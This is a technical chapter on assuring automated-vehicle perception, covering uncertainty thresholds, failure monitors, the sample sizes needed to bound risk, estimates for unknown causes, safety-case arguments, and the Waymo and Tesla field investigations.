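Before any threshold was applied, the three-out-of-four rule left 14% of the labelled cars on KITTI and 60% on nuScenes without a matching detection. If a threshold then kept 29% of the correct detections on nuScenes, the planner would receive only about 12% of the labelled cars.

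### Why the usual score did not reveal the problem in rain

Researchers often judge an uncertainty measure by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A developer might reasonably expect an uncertainty threshold to keep working as long as the AUROC does not fall.

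| Transfer | Indicator | AUROC | Share of detections that are wrong, before any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

The score fell with distance, as expected. It rose slightly in rain, but the average wrong share per frame also rose from 0.09 to 0.17 with the threshold chosen for the exploratory limit of 0.1.

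AUROC does not account for how common wrong detections are. If 670 of 1,000 detections in clear weather are correct and 330 are wrong, a threshold that accepts 60% of the correct ones and 16.6% of the wrong ones accepts 402 and 55, so 12% of the accepted detections are wrong. If 580 are correct and 420 are wrong in rain, the same acceptance rates give 348 and 70, and the wrong share rises to 17%, although the threshold separates correct from wrong detections as well as before.

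The acceptance rates in this example are invented, but the results match the increase from 0.12 to 0.17 that Patel and Jung found when they pooled all accepted detections. The per-frame average rose more steeply because the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames. In that average, a frame whose only accepted detection is wrong counts as 100% wrong.

The threshold used on nuScenes was too lenient for KITTI, which is another problem that AUROC cannot show. The networks agreed more closely on KITTI, so the median spatial indicator of correct detections fell from 0.23 to 0.12. Wrong detections also had lower values, so the old threshold accepted about 25% of them, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

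Patel and Jung do not claim that rain caused the change in the wrong share. The rainy scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, there are only 24 of them, and they are not labeled by rain intensity. But the result shows that a good AUROC in rain is not enough to approve a threshold for use in rain.

### Frames and recorded sequences

All of these outcomes treat frames as independent, although the labelled frames in nuScenes are only half a second apart. When Patel and Jung split the frames at random, one frame could also help choose the threshold while its neighbour helped test it.

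They therefore repeated the analysis with whole recordings as the units, and the number of decided outcomes fell from 168 to 5. All five outcomes were "applicable", and all were on nuScenes at the exploratory limit of 0.1.

The zero-failure formula from the last chapter explains the collapse. At a limit of 1%, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 independent units, and testing it takes another 368. The test needs more because it allows an error of 2.5% on each side. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, and KITTI's has 45. After the division, each step had only 9 to 12 rainy recordings. Even with no false acceptances, ten rainy recordings could support a limit of only about 31%.

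The 299 and 368 are also minimums. If the share of errors in the sample averages half the limit, choosing a threshold takes roughly 1,800 units.

Counting whole recordings may be too strict, because 40 frames surely contain more information than one. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The frame-level test in rain had 414 frames from 24 recordings, or about 17 each. Let ρ be how strongly the results within a recording resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If ρ were 0.2, the 414 frames would be equivalent to about 97 independent frames, far fewer than the 368 needed. At the same ρ, about 90 recordings of that size would be enough.

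Patel and Jung left measuring this dependence for future work. Such a correction also describes averages, so it would not preserve the exact guarantee of Learn then Test. Recordings are not necessarily independent either, because many nuScenes scenes come from one drive by one vehicle on one day.

The sequence-level result therefore doesn't show whether thresholds transfer. At 10⁻² no threshold passed even in the condition where the team chose it, so two of the best-known public data sets could not support a 1% limit in clear weather either. 667 separate rainy scenes of 20 seconds each would take less than four hours to record, but they would have to come from many different drives.

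Patel and Jung acknowledge several other limits. Some detections counted as wrong may be real cars that nobody labelled. On KITTI they count 1,536 such candidates at one threshold, which they did not check. The detector builds each detection around a box from its first network, so it misses any car that this network misses, even if the other three find it. On nuScenes they trained the networks for about half the usual time, which may partly explain why the networks missed 60% of the cars. They tested only one type of detector, and only on cars, not pedestrians.

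### False detections and lost targets

The bound that Patel and Jung test limits only false detections, so a detector that never reports a pedestrian would pass it. Rejecting uncertain boxes also makes lost targets more likely, because a person with only five lidar points tends to get low confidence scores and inconsistent boxes. Patel and Jung recognise this and say a safety argument would also need a limit on missed objects, which a team could test in the same way.

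Taylor and colleagues did something similar with a camera. They use conformal risk control to choose a confidence threshold at which the detector misses, on average, at most 20% of the objects in an image. Their bad-weather images come from DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms.

A single threshold for all of DAWN missed 25.1% of objects in fog, above the 20% limit, and exceeded that limit in fog in 98% of 200 random divisions of the data. On BDD100K, a larger set of road images, a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Choosing a separate threshold for each condition brought the miss rate within the limit in every condition. But the detector then output 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image on DAWN and 43 to 117 at night, and a car that treated 117 false boxes as obstacles could not drive.

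Between 11% and 18% of the objects never appeared in the detector's output, even at the lowest score it kept, so no score threshold can bring the miss rate below that share. The same applies to people who return no lidar points.

A matching test for the running example would need a different formula and would also have to use the per-encounter requirement from the chapter on specification. Each encounter would have a value of 1 if the vehicle loses the person for longer than the critical time, and 0 otherwise.

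The team would also have to sort lost people into "near" and "far". Patel and Jung sort each detection by the position of its box, which suits false detections because they have no true position. A person the detector misses has no box, so her position must come from another source, such as a drone.

The same threshold would have to satisfy both the limit on lost people and the limit on false detections. Learn then Test can check a threshold against several limits at once, and Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrate this with limits on missed objects, inaccurate outlines and wrong labels in photographs. However, their limit on missed objects was 50%, and if the limits are strict enough for a car, there may be no threshold that passes both tests.

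Testing the threshold would also take about 3,700 more loss-free encounters in heavy rain. The 3,000 that the last chapter required for a limit of 1,000 losses per million would only be enough to choose the threshold.

### Estimating performance situation by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate how many people a detector finds, without setting a pass mark. Their method divides the operational design domain (ODD) into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate estimate for each. It then combines the estimates using the law of total probability from the last chapter, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. It also tracks how uncertain each estimate is.

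Each estimate of the share of objects detected adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts, so after r detections and s misses it is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). This keeps a tiny sample from producing an extreme figure. The test data contained a single truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, so the estimated share is 1/3 instead of zero.

Herd and colleagues applied the method to a camera detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K. For people, the results included:

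| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

The overall figure does not show how poorly the detector performed in fog. Herd and colleagues list fog at dawn among the situations where performance looks adequate but the data are scarce, which is odd because the detector found only five of 22 people there. If the 22 were independent, a 95% interval for the detection rate would run from about 0.10 to 0.44, well below the overall figure. More data would still help, because several of those people may have been in the same few images.

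Weighting the situations gave the same overall estimate as pooling all the images, 0.653, because the weights came from those same images. The weighted estimate would differ for a city with more fog. Its uncertainty score was 21 times higher than that of the pooled estimate, which probably reflects the actual uncertainty better.

Compared with the test by Patel and Jung, CUBICS addresses the more relevant error and gives a usable estimate from little data. But it does not guarantee that a limit holds, and it treats each person as an independent trial with a fixed chance of detection in each situation. Herd and colleagues point out that misses may cluster in conditions their situations do not distinguish, such as dark clothing at night. CUBICS also counts a missed person nearby the same as one far away.

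The method depends on correct weather labels, because a small error in recognising clear weather can make a detector look safe in fog. Herd and colleagues tested the effect of mislabelling by moving up to half of the clear-day results into the fog category. If just 1% of the clear-day results carry the fog label, the estimate for fog rises from 0.25 to 0.51. At 10% it is 0.63, apparently based on almost 450 people instead of 22, and the uncertainty score falls from 0.083 to 0.004. These results appear to conflict with their conclusion that mislabelling mainly blurs the differences and does not lead to overconfident estimates.

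### A threshold for each condition

When a threshold fails in a new condition, the developers can choose a different one for that condition. According to Patel and Jung, the detector's supplier would do this, while the vehicle manufacturer could restrict the function or add a safeguard in tracking, sensor fusion or planning. If it is unclear whether the threshold holds, they advise recording more data and treating the condition as unverified in the meantime.

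If each type of weather has its own threshold and meets the limit, any mixture of them also meets it. The team therefore no longer has to assume how often it rains, the assumption that caused problems in the last chapter. The same approach doesn't work for distance, because one frame can contain both near and far cars.

The car has to select the right threshold for the conditions. It can get the distance from the bounding box, but it needs a signal to detect rain. Suppose the wrong share in rain is 9% with the rain threshold and 17% with the dry one. If the signal misses a fifth of the rainy frames, the average in rain is 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 17%, or 10.6%. This exceeds a limit of 10%, although each threshold met the limit in its own condition. Patel and Jung therefore say that the signal's errors must count towards the limit.

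A team can avoid the signal by finding one threshold that passes in every condition. In the experiments, a common threshold for near and far cars never failed the test, but it accepted fewer correct detections of near cars than the threshold chosen for them. This seems a poor trade-off, because the system misses nearby cars to avoid false detections far away.

Separate thresholds also don't improve the detector. Taylor and colleagues added up missed objects and false alarms, weighted by importance, and found that the total with separate thresholds was between 0.98 and 1.03 times the total with a single one. Separate thresholds move errors from one condition to another, which helps meet a limit in each but can't make up for missing lidar returns.

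### Monitors that recognise the condition or the failure

A run-time monitor is software that tries to recognise, while the car is driving, either a condition such as fog or a failure of the detector itself. Its missed detections and false alarms both matter. The lidar channel discussed earlier lost ten people per million encounters, half of them in heavy rain. If the car recognises heavy rain in 95% of cases and avoids the danger, perhaps by slowing down, losses in heavy rain fall from 5 per million encounters to 0.25, and the total falls from 10 to about 5.

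The monitor also makes the total less sensitive to a wrong estimate of how common heavy rain is. If heavy rain accounts for 2% of encounters instead of 0.5%, the total is about 25 per million without the monitor and less than 6 with it, well within the limit of ten. These figures assume that the 5% of heavy rain that the monitor misses is no heavier than the rest. If the monitor misses the heaviest downpours, the benefit is much smaller.

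There is little evidence that monitors can do this. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera alone, but their estimators did not isolate fog, the condition in which the single threshold had failed. They now propose estimating how likely each box is to be real, without using weather labels. That estimate was accurate on ordinary road images, but in DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability of about 9% were real. The detector would reject some boxes it should keep because the estimate, like the thresholds, is less reliable in new conditions.

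*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes two monitors. One raises an alarm when the outputs of different perception models disagree, and the other detects unfamiliar scenes. Both worked in the first trials, but those trials were qualitative and gave no alarm rates. They also did not test the automatic switch to a backup driving mode. The first monitor can't raise an alarm about a person whom all the models miss.

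Other monitors try to predict missed objects directly. *TRIM* (2026) tracks a lidar detector's internal activity over several frames, without retraining the detector. On nuScenes, this distinguished failures better than an otherwise identical monitor that used single frames. The reasoning is that failures often develop gradually, as a sensor degrades or an object disappears from view. This applies better to a pedestrian who becomes harder to detect as rain worsens than to one who steps out from behind a van. However, the earlier results in rain showed that distinguishing failures better does not ensure that an alarm threshold set in one condition will catch enough of them in another.

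*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor on cases in which a camera detector missed a person. It argues that this is more direct than measuring how unusual an image is and predicting the detector's errors from that. This seems right for the dark coat, which is not unusual.

A monitor that can flag a missed person cannot necessarily replace the detector, because the monitor's task is easier. It only has to signal that the detector may have missed someone, without saying where, and the car can respond by slowing down. The monitor is still a learned component, so the developers need to show how often it fails in rain, fog and darkness, using enough independent recordings of each.

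### Lower speed and a narrower domain

In *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) mention changes to the function, extra sensors and fail-safe mechanisms among the usual remedies. Driving more slowly is probably the most dependable change to the function, because it helps even when the detector does not improve.

Suppose a lidar reliably finds pedestrians up to 60 metres away in dry weather but only up to 30 metres in heavy rain. The tracker needs three frames, or 0.3 seconds, to confirm a person, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car can stop within 60 metres from about 97 km/h and within 30 metres from about 67 km/h. Halving the range therefore lowers the safe speed by less than a third, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If wet asphalt also cuts braking to 5 metres per second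 squared, the safe speed in heavy rain is about 57 km/h.

These figures leave no margin, and they apply only to a person who is already in the lane. They also depend on a reliable range of 30 metres, which the team still has to demonstrate in rain. But that may be easier than demonstrating 60 metres, because a person at closer range returns more points.

Excluding heavy rain from the ODD removes the need for such evidence, as long as the car can tell when it is leaving the ODD. This is easy for some conditions. A map shows whether the car is on a motorway, and a clock and calendar show whether it is dark. Rain is harder because it can begin mid-journey, and a car that needs a few seconds to hand over to its driver will drive in the rain for that long. Developers should therefore set the rainfall limit some way below the rate at which the detector starts to fail. Fog is even harder if the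 camera can't recognise it.

No restriction of this kind can exclude people in dark coats, because the car can't switch itself off for a person it hasn't detected and the developers can't choose what people wear. The developers could slow the car everywhere at night, whether or not anyone in dark clothing is nearby, or fit another sensor that detects such people.

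## Unknown conditions and the decision to release

Developers know that rain and dark coats make the lidar lose people, so they can slow the car in rain or add a sensor that helps detect people in dark coats. Before release, they also have to judge the risk from conditions that nobody has found yet.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour, which gives four areas:

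| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pale coat at 30 metres on a dry night | Area 2: a dark coat at 70 metres in heavy rain |
| Unknown | Area 4: an untested scene that the car would handle | Area 3: an untested scene in which the car would lose someone |

Developers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3. Discovering a dangerous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2 but doesn't make the car safer, because the car would still lose track of the same person. The risk falls only when developers improve the system or restrict its use.

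According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the team first tests known hazardous scenarios under clause 10, then explores for unknown ones under clause 11, and finally evaluates the remaining risk under clause 12. If the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion at any step, the team modifies the system. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) quotes the standard as requiring that, for area 3, the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario be "sufficiently small". ISO suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but gives no probabilities for hazardous scenarios.

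Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, explain why accounting for unknown conditions is harder than ordinary measurement. An astronomer who models two planets can estimate their positions better with every observation. But if the model omits a third planet, better estimates for the first two don't correct it. Gansch and Adee call ignorance of what a model omits ontological uncertainty, and they expect developers to argue before release that little of it remains.

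### The chance that the next cause is new

Suppose a team drives inside the ODD and logs every pedestrian whom the lidar channel loses, however briefly. It records 200 losses and assigns a cause to each (the numbers are invented):

| Cause | Losses |
|---|---|
| Parked cars | 60 |
| Spray from lorries | 50 |
| Dark coats | 45 |
| Heavy rain | 20 |
| Umbrellas | 15 |
| Ten other causes, seen once each | 10 |

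Suppose 200 lost targets have been traced to their causes, and ten of those causes appear only once, such as a person carrying a ladder or a person sitting on the kerb. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next lost target has a cause not seen before is Φ₁/n, where Φ₁ is the number of causes seen exactly once and n is the number of lost targets (*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials*, 2026). Here it is 10/200, or 5%.

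This works because each loss in the log can be treated in turn as a new one and compared with the other 199. Its cause is missing from them only if it is one of the ten causes seen once. On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n, or half a percentage point here. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) traces the method to I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

If the lidar channel loses ten people per million critical encounters, which is the limit derived earlier, about 0.5 per million are lost from causes not on the list. This assumes that brief losses and dangerous ones have the same mix of causes. The team can hardly avoid that assumption, because collecting 200 dangerous losses at this rate would take 20 million critical encounters.

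The estimate also depends on how the team groups causes. If it groups the ten single losses under "unusual posture or object", no cause has occurred only once and the estimate falls to zero. If it treats every coat and street as a separate cause, all 200 losses are unique and the estimate is 100%. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) reports a similar effect in 1,104 hours of simulated driving. One coarse set of scenario classes was 97% covered about halfway through, while the finest set still had 3,702 unseen classes at the end.

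A listed condition can also be poorly understood. A team with data on only two people with umbrellas can't estimate how often the lidar loses such people. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to include conditions with too little data as well as those with none.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how much data a team needs to encounter every scenario category above a given frequency. For a single category that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, the zero-failure formula gives about 30,000 scenarios for 95% confidence of encountering it at least once. Covering all such categories takes more data, and encountering a category once is not enough to test how the system performs in it.

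### When to stop looking

A team that recalculates the estimate every week and releases the car at the first low figure may be relying on a figure that was low by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit that remains valid however often the team recalculates it. They developed it for AI systems such as coding agents, but the mathematics would also apply to cars.

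They explain it as a gambler betting that the chance of a new kind of failure is below a threshold u. After each test, the gambler's capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(u − x)

where λ is the size of the bet and x is 1 if the test produced a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise. As long as the true chance is above u, the gambler loses on average and is unlikely ever to multiply the capital by 20. If that happens, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below u. The conclusion stays valid if testing continues, because finding more kinds of failure can only reduce the chance that the next one is new. The actual method spreads the capital over many bets with different sizes and starting times.

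Li and colleagues distinguished 538 kinds of failure in records of real coding sessions, and needed an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%. A car needs a far lower limit. To show that the perception system loses a person because of a new cause in at most one in ten million encounters, the team needs about 30 million encounters without such a loss, as many as the direct test of the whole car requires.

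*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds the objection that there may be too many rare triggers for a company to afford to find enough of them. Suppose ten undiscovered causes each make the system lose one person per million encounters. After three million encounters, the team will have seen about 95% of them. If there are instead 10,000 causes that each do so once per billion encounters, the total risk is the same, but the team will have seen only about 30 of them, and fixing those removes 0.3% of the risk. The Good-Turing estimate would at least reveal the problem, because nearly all of the 30 would have occurred only once.

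The estimate applies only to driving like that in the log. If electric scooters arrive in the city later, the team can't use the log to estimate how often the lidar loses their riders. Li and colleagues can correct for a change in the mix of tasks by weighting each test, but only if the team knows how much more common a given kind of task has become and the tests could have included it. Their method for imperfect labels also requires every true failure to have some chance of being checked, so it doesn't cover pedestrians whom both the sensors and the labellers miss.

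Retraining the network can make the log out of date too, so the team would have to log the causes again.

### Generated edge cases

A team can generate unusual scenes instead of waiting to meet them on the road. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a way to do this with two language models that run on a laptop. One model writes a scenario as structured text. The other criticises it against a description of the environment and its rules, and the first revises it. A simulator then runs the scenario. If the system under test does badly, the program prompts for similar scenarios. Otherwise, it prompts for something different from the recent ones.

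A simulated robot with a seven-beam lidar had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order. Each of three methods produced 512 scenarios, and the robot tried each scenario 50 times. It succeeded in 82.0% and 79.6% of runs on scenarios from two random generators, and in fewer on scenarios from the language models. By the robot's reward score, the language models' scenarios were generally easier than the random ones, but more of them were extremely hard.

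This is reasonable evidence that the method finds difficult cases. However, the robot had trained with obstacles of one size and was tested with some up to three times as large, so an ordinary checklist might have found some of the same weaknesses.

The scenario with the lowest reward led to 89 collisions in 50 runs, although its text description includes a clear corridor near the start that should reduce crashes. Hodge and colleagues use these descriptions to identify triggering conditions, so engineers should check each description against the actual layout.

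The method moves scenarios from area 3 to area 2. It can't measure how large area 3 is, because the program deliberately searches for failures. If a car loses the pedestrian in 30% of generated scenes, that figure depends on what the language model was asked for and doesn't measure how often this would happen on real roads. To convert it into a risk, a team would need to know how often each scene occurs in traffic and how likely the generator was to produce it.

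Such frequencies are hard to obtain. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) suggests taking them from crash data, labelled recordings, weather records and road maintenance reports, but notes that triggering conditions depend on each other and on the scenario. In the lidar example, the simulator must also reproduce weak and missing returns realistically, and the setup with a seven-beam sensor in a room of blocks does not test this.

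### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance argument joins the team's evidence, which includes test-track runs, recorded drives, simulations and a list of causes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property, evidence as something that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that connects the two. For example, "the detector passed 3,000 encounters in heavy rain" is evidence. It supports the claim "the detector loses fewer than one person in 1,000 in heavy rain" only with an argument that the encounters were independent and resembled real ones.

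Goal structuring notation represents an argument as a tree. Rectangles contain claims, called goals. Parallelograms contain the strategies for splitting claims into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom refer to the evidence. Assumptions appear in ovals beside the claims that depend on them. The diagram makes it easier to spot a claim with nothing beneath it, but doesn't make the argument stronger.

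In 2021, Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which is guidance on building safety arguments for machine learning. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a ready-made argument pattern that developers complete for their own component. In the data stage, for example, they must argue that the recordings are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so developers must take the safety requirements from an analysis of the whole vehicle.

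ISO/PAS 8800 has a similar structure. Its August 2024 draft has a clause on assurance arguments and an annex with an example pattern for supervised learning. The annex includes "assurance claim points", places where developers attach a second argument for trusting an assumption, a step of reasoning or a piece of evidence. One subclause covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. An argument for the lidar needs both, because a team can count lost pedestrians but has to reason about whether its list of clothing is complete.

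UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers the whole automated vehicle. It requires a safety case and lists many topics that the case must address, so that developers don't overlook them. It also calls for independent assessment. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it sets no maximum accident rate.

### An argument for the lost target

A simplified argument for the running example could have this top claim: lost pedestrians cause at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour inside the ODD. Using the figures from the earlier derivation, the team supports it with four smaller claims:

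1. The lidar channel loses at most ten people per million critical encounters, as shown by staged encounters in rain and by ordinary drives.
2. The camera channel meets the same limit, with similar evidence.
3. At most 1% of the losses in either channel strike both, as shown by running both detectors on the same recordings.
4. Causes that nobody has found don't break these limits, as shown by the log of losses and the Good-Turing estimate.

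The team's assumptions include a rate of one critical encounter per hour, a figure for the share of encounters that happen in heavy rain, and traffic that stays similar to that in the test drives. The team also assumes that its work under ISO 26262 has dealt with broken hardware.

The argument is weakest where it combines the third and fourth claims. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 0.5 lidar losses per million encounters have unknown causes. If all of these causes also make the camera fail, the car loses track of one person in every two million encounters, five times the permitted rate. The camera can therefore share at most a fifth of these losses, even if it shares none of the lidar's other losses.

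The team can check whether the camera found the pedestrian in the ten losses with causes seen only once. Even if it did in all ten, the 95% upper limit on the shared fraction would be 26%, which is too high. Fourteen successes in fourteen such losses would bring the limit just low enough, but only if causes not yet found resemble those found once. The team can't test a camera in a condition it hasn't identified, so it has to argue from how the sensors work that they are unlikely to fail together.

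### Whether conformity bounds the risk

A company could write this argument, have an assessor check it against every clause, and still be wrong about the shared losses. Critics of safety standards have long objected that conformity shows that a team followed a process, not that the risk is below a limit. John McDermid of the University of York made a version of this objection in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), pointing out that little evidence connected the processes prescribed for software with the failure rates expected from them.

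Hodge and colleagues make a related complaint that ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what developers must achieve but not how to verify and quantify it.

Critics of safety cases include Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

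Defenders of process requirements reply that nobody can measure a rate of 10⁻⁷ before release, so some of the confidence has to come from good practice. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby formulated this argument mathematically in 2012. A careful process can support a probability that a simple program has no faults, and a program with no faults never fails. This argument is a good defence of ordinary software standards, but it doesn't apply to a learned detector, because the developers already know that the detector loses people and have to estimate how often.

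ISO 21448 requires more than a process, because developers must set an acceptance criterion and evaluate the residual risk against it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues also value the safety case because it makes people state their claims and baselines. An outside assessor can challenge the 1% figure for shared losses only if somebody has written it down. Both points are fair, but the manufacturer still chooses the criterion and most of the evidence, so the certificate is only as informative as the weakest claim the assessor accepted.

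### Watching the car in use

Because some dangerous conditions will remain unknown at release, ISO 21448 has a clause on the operation phase, which covers what to observe and how to evaluate and resolve problems. UL 4600 ties monitoring to the safety argument through safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim no longer holds. For the lidar, one indicator could be the number of pedestrians first tracked within 20 metres of the car.

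This kind of indirect measurement is necessary because a car cannot directly detect that it has lost a pedestrian. It can record signs of a possible loss, such as a track that appears suddenly, a disagreement between the lidar and the camera, or braking by the driver. If the lidar and camera channels both miss a person throughout the encounter and the car doesn't hit her, there may be no record at all.

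Waymo's experience in 2024 shows field monitoring working fairly well. On 21 May, one of its driverless taxis hit a wooden utility pole at about 13 km/h while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. The taxi was empty and nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's recall report, such a collision could happen when the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the driving surface, the software gave the pole a low "damage score", and the pole stood in the car's intended path.

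The low score is a functional insufficiency, and a pole standing level with the roadway is part of the triggering condition. Waymo corrected the scores, added road edges to its map and recalled all 672 vehicles for the update. The scenario moved from area 3 to area 2 only when a collision revealed it, and the update moves it to area 1 if the fix works.

### Tesla crashes in reduced visibility

The second case is closer to the running example. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while the system was in use. A pedestrian died in one of the crashes. FSD is a camera-based driver assistance system, and the driver must watch the road at all times.

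NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the problem under investigation as the software's failure to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver appropriately. According to the NHTSA findings quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the system gave no alert in the reviewed crashes until immediately before impact. In each crash, FSD also "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

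The monitor and the detector depended on the same cameras, so glare could affect both. Tesla updated the monitor after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes under review. It may also help in many cases that never became crashes, but crash reports can't show this.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the first stage and opened an engineering analysis, which often comes before a recall. The agency will examine whether the system can detect degradation and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first stage.

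NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information in July, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the news site Electrek. One was for everything related to an internal document whose title translates as "radar saves us". Tesla had until 12 August to reply. The investigation still seems to have been open in the autumn, since Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, about a crash on 13 October, describes it in the present tense.

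The case also shows how incomplete field data can be. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. In a separate inquiry, NHTSA (2025) asked why Tesla had submitted crash reports late. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, so the worst crashes may be missing from the data.

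### Whether old evidence survives a new network

When monitoring reveals a weakness, developers often retrain the network. ISO's 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 groups retraining with renewed validation, approval and deployment, and provides for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. Lee, Zhu and colleagues note that a conventional safety case assumes a stable configuration, and that frequent model updates undermine this assumption.

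Some evidence can carry over. The new network loses a person either where the old one also lost her or where the old one found her, so

P(new loses) ≤ P(old loses) + P(new loses and old finds)

Suppose tests showed that the old network loses at most ten people per million encounters. The team then runs both networks on 300,000 fresh encounters, and the new one loses nobody whom the old one found. The rate of such losses is therefore at most ten per million, so the new network loses at most 20 per million in total. Each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, but the total holds with only 90%, because either limit could be wrong. The comparison needs few labels, because the old network's detections serve as the reference, but both networks must be able to use the same sensor data. It can't show that the new network is better, because the new limit is always higher than the old one.

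Version 15 of Tesla's FSD, which Tesla began to release on 21 November 2026, is a larger change. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), Tesla trained its new vision encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images, on millions of internet videos. Tesla credits the encoder with improving the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25, but hasn't defined a critical intervention or given the baseline for the comparison.

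Tesla's latest safety report lists one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged, compared with one per 2.0 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Nobody has independently audited these figures. The report came out in October, before customers had version 15, so its figures are evidence about earlier networks.

A Tesla engineer also called version 15 "25x safer" than version 14. If the claim referred to major collisions, and version 14 had one per six million miles, version 15 would have one per 150 million. By the zero-failure formula, Tesla would need about 450 million miles without a major collision to support the claim with 95% confidence.
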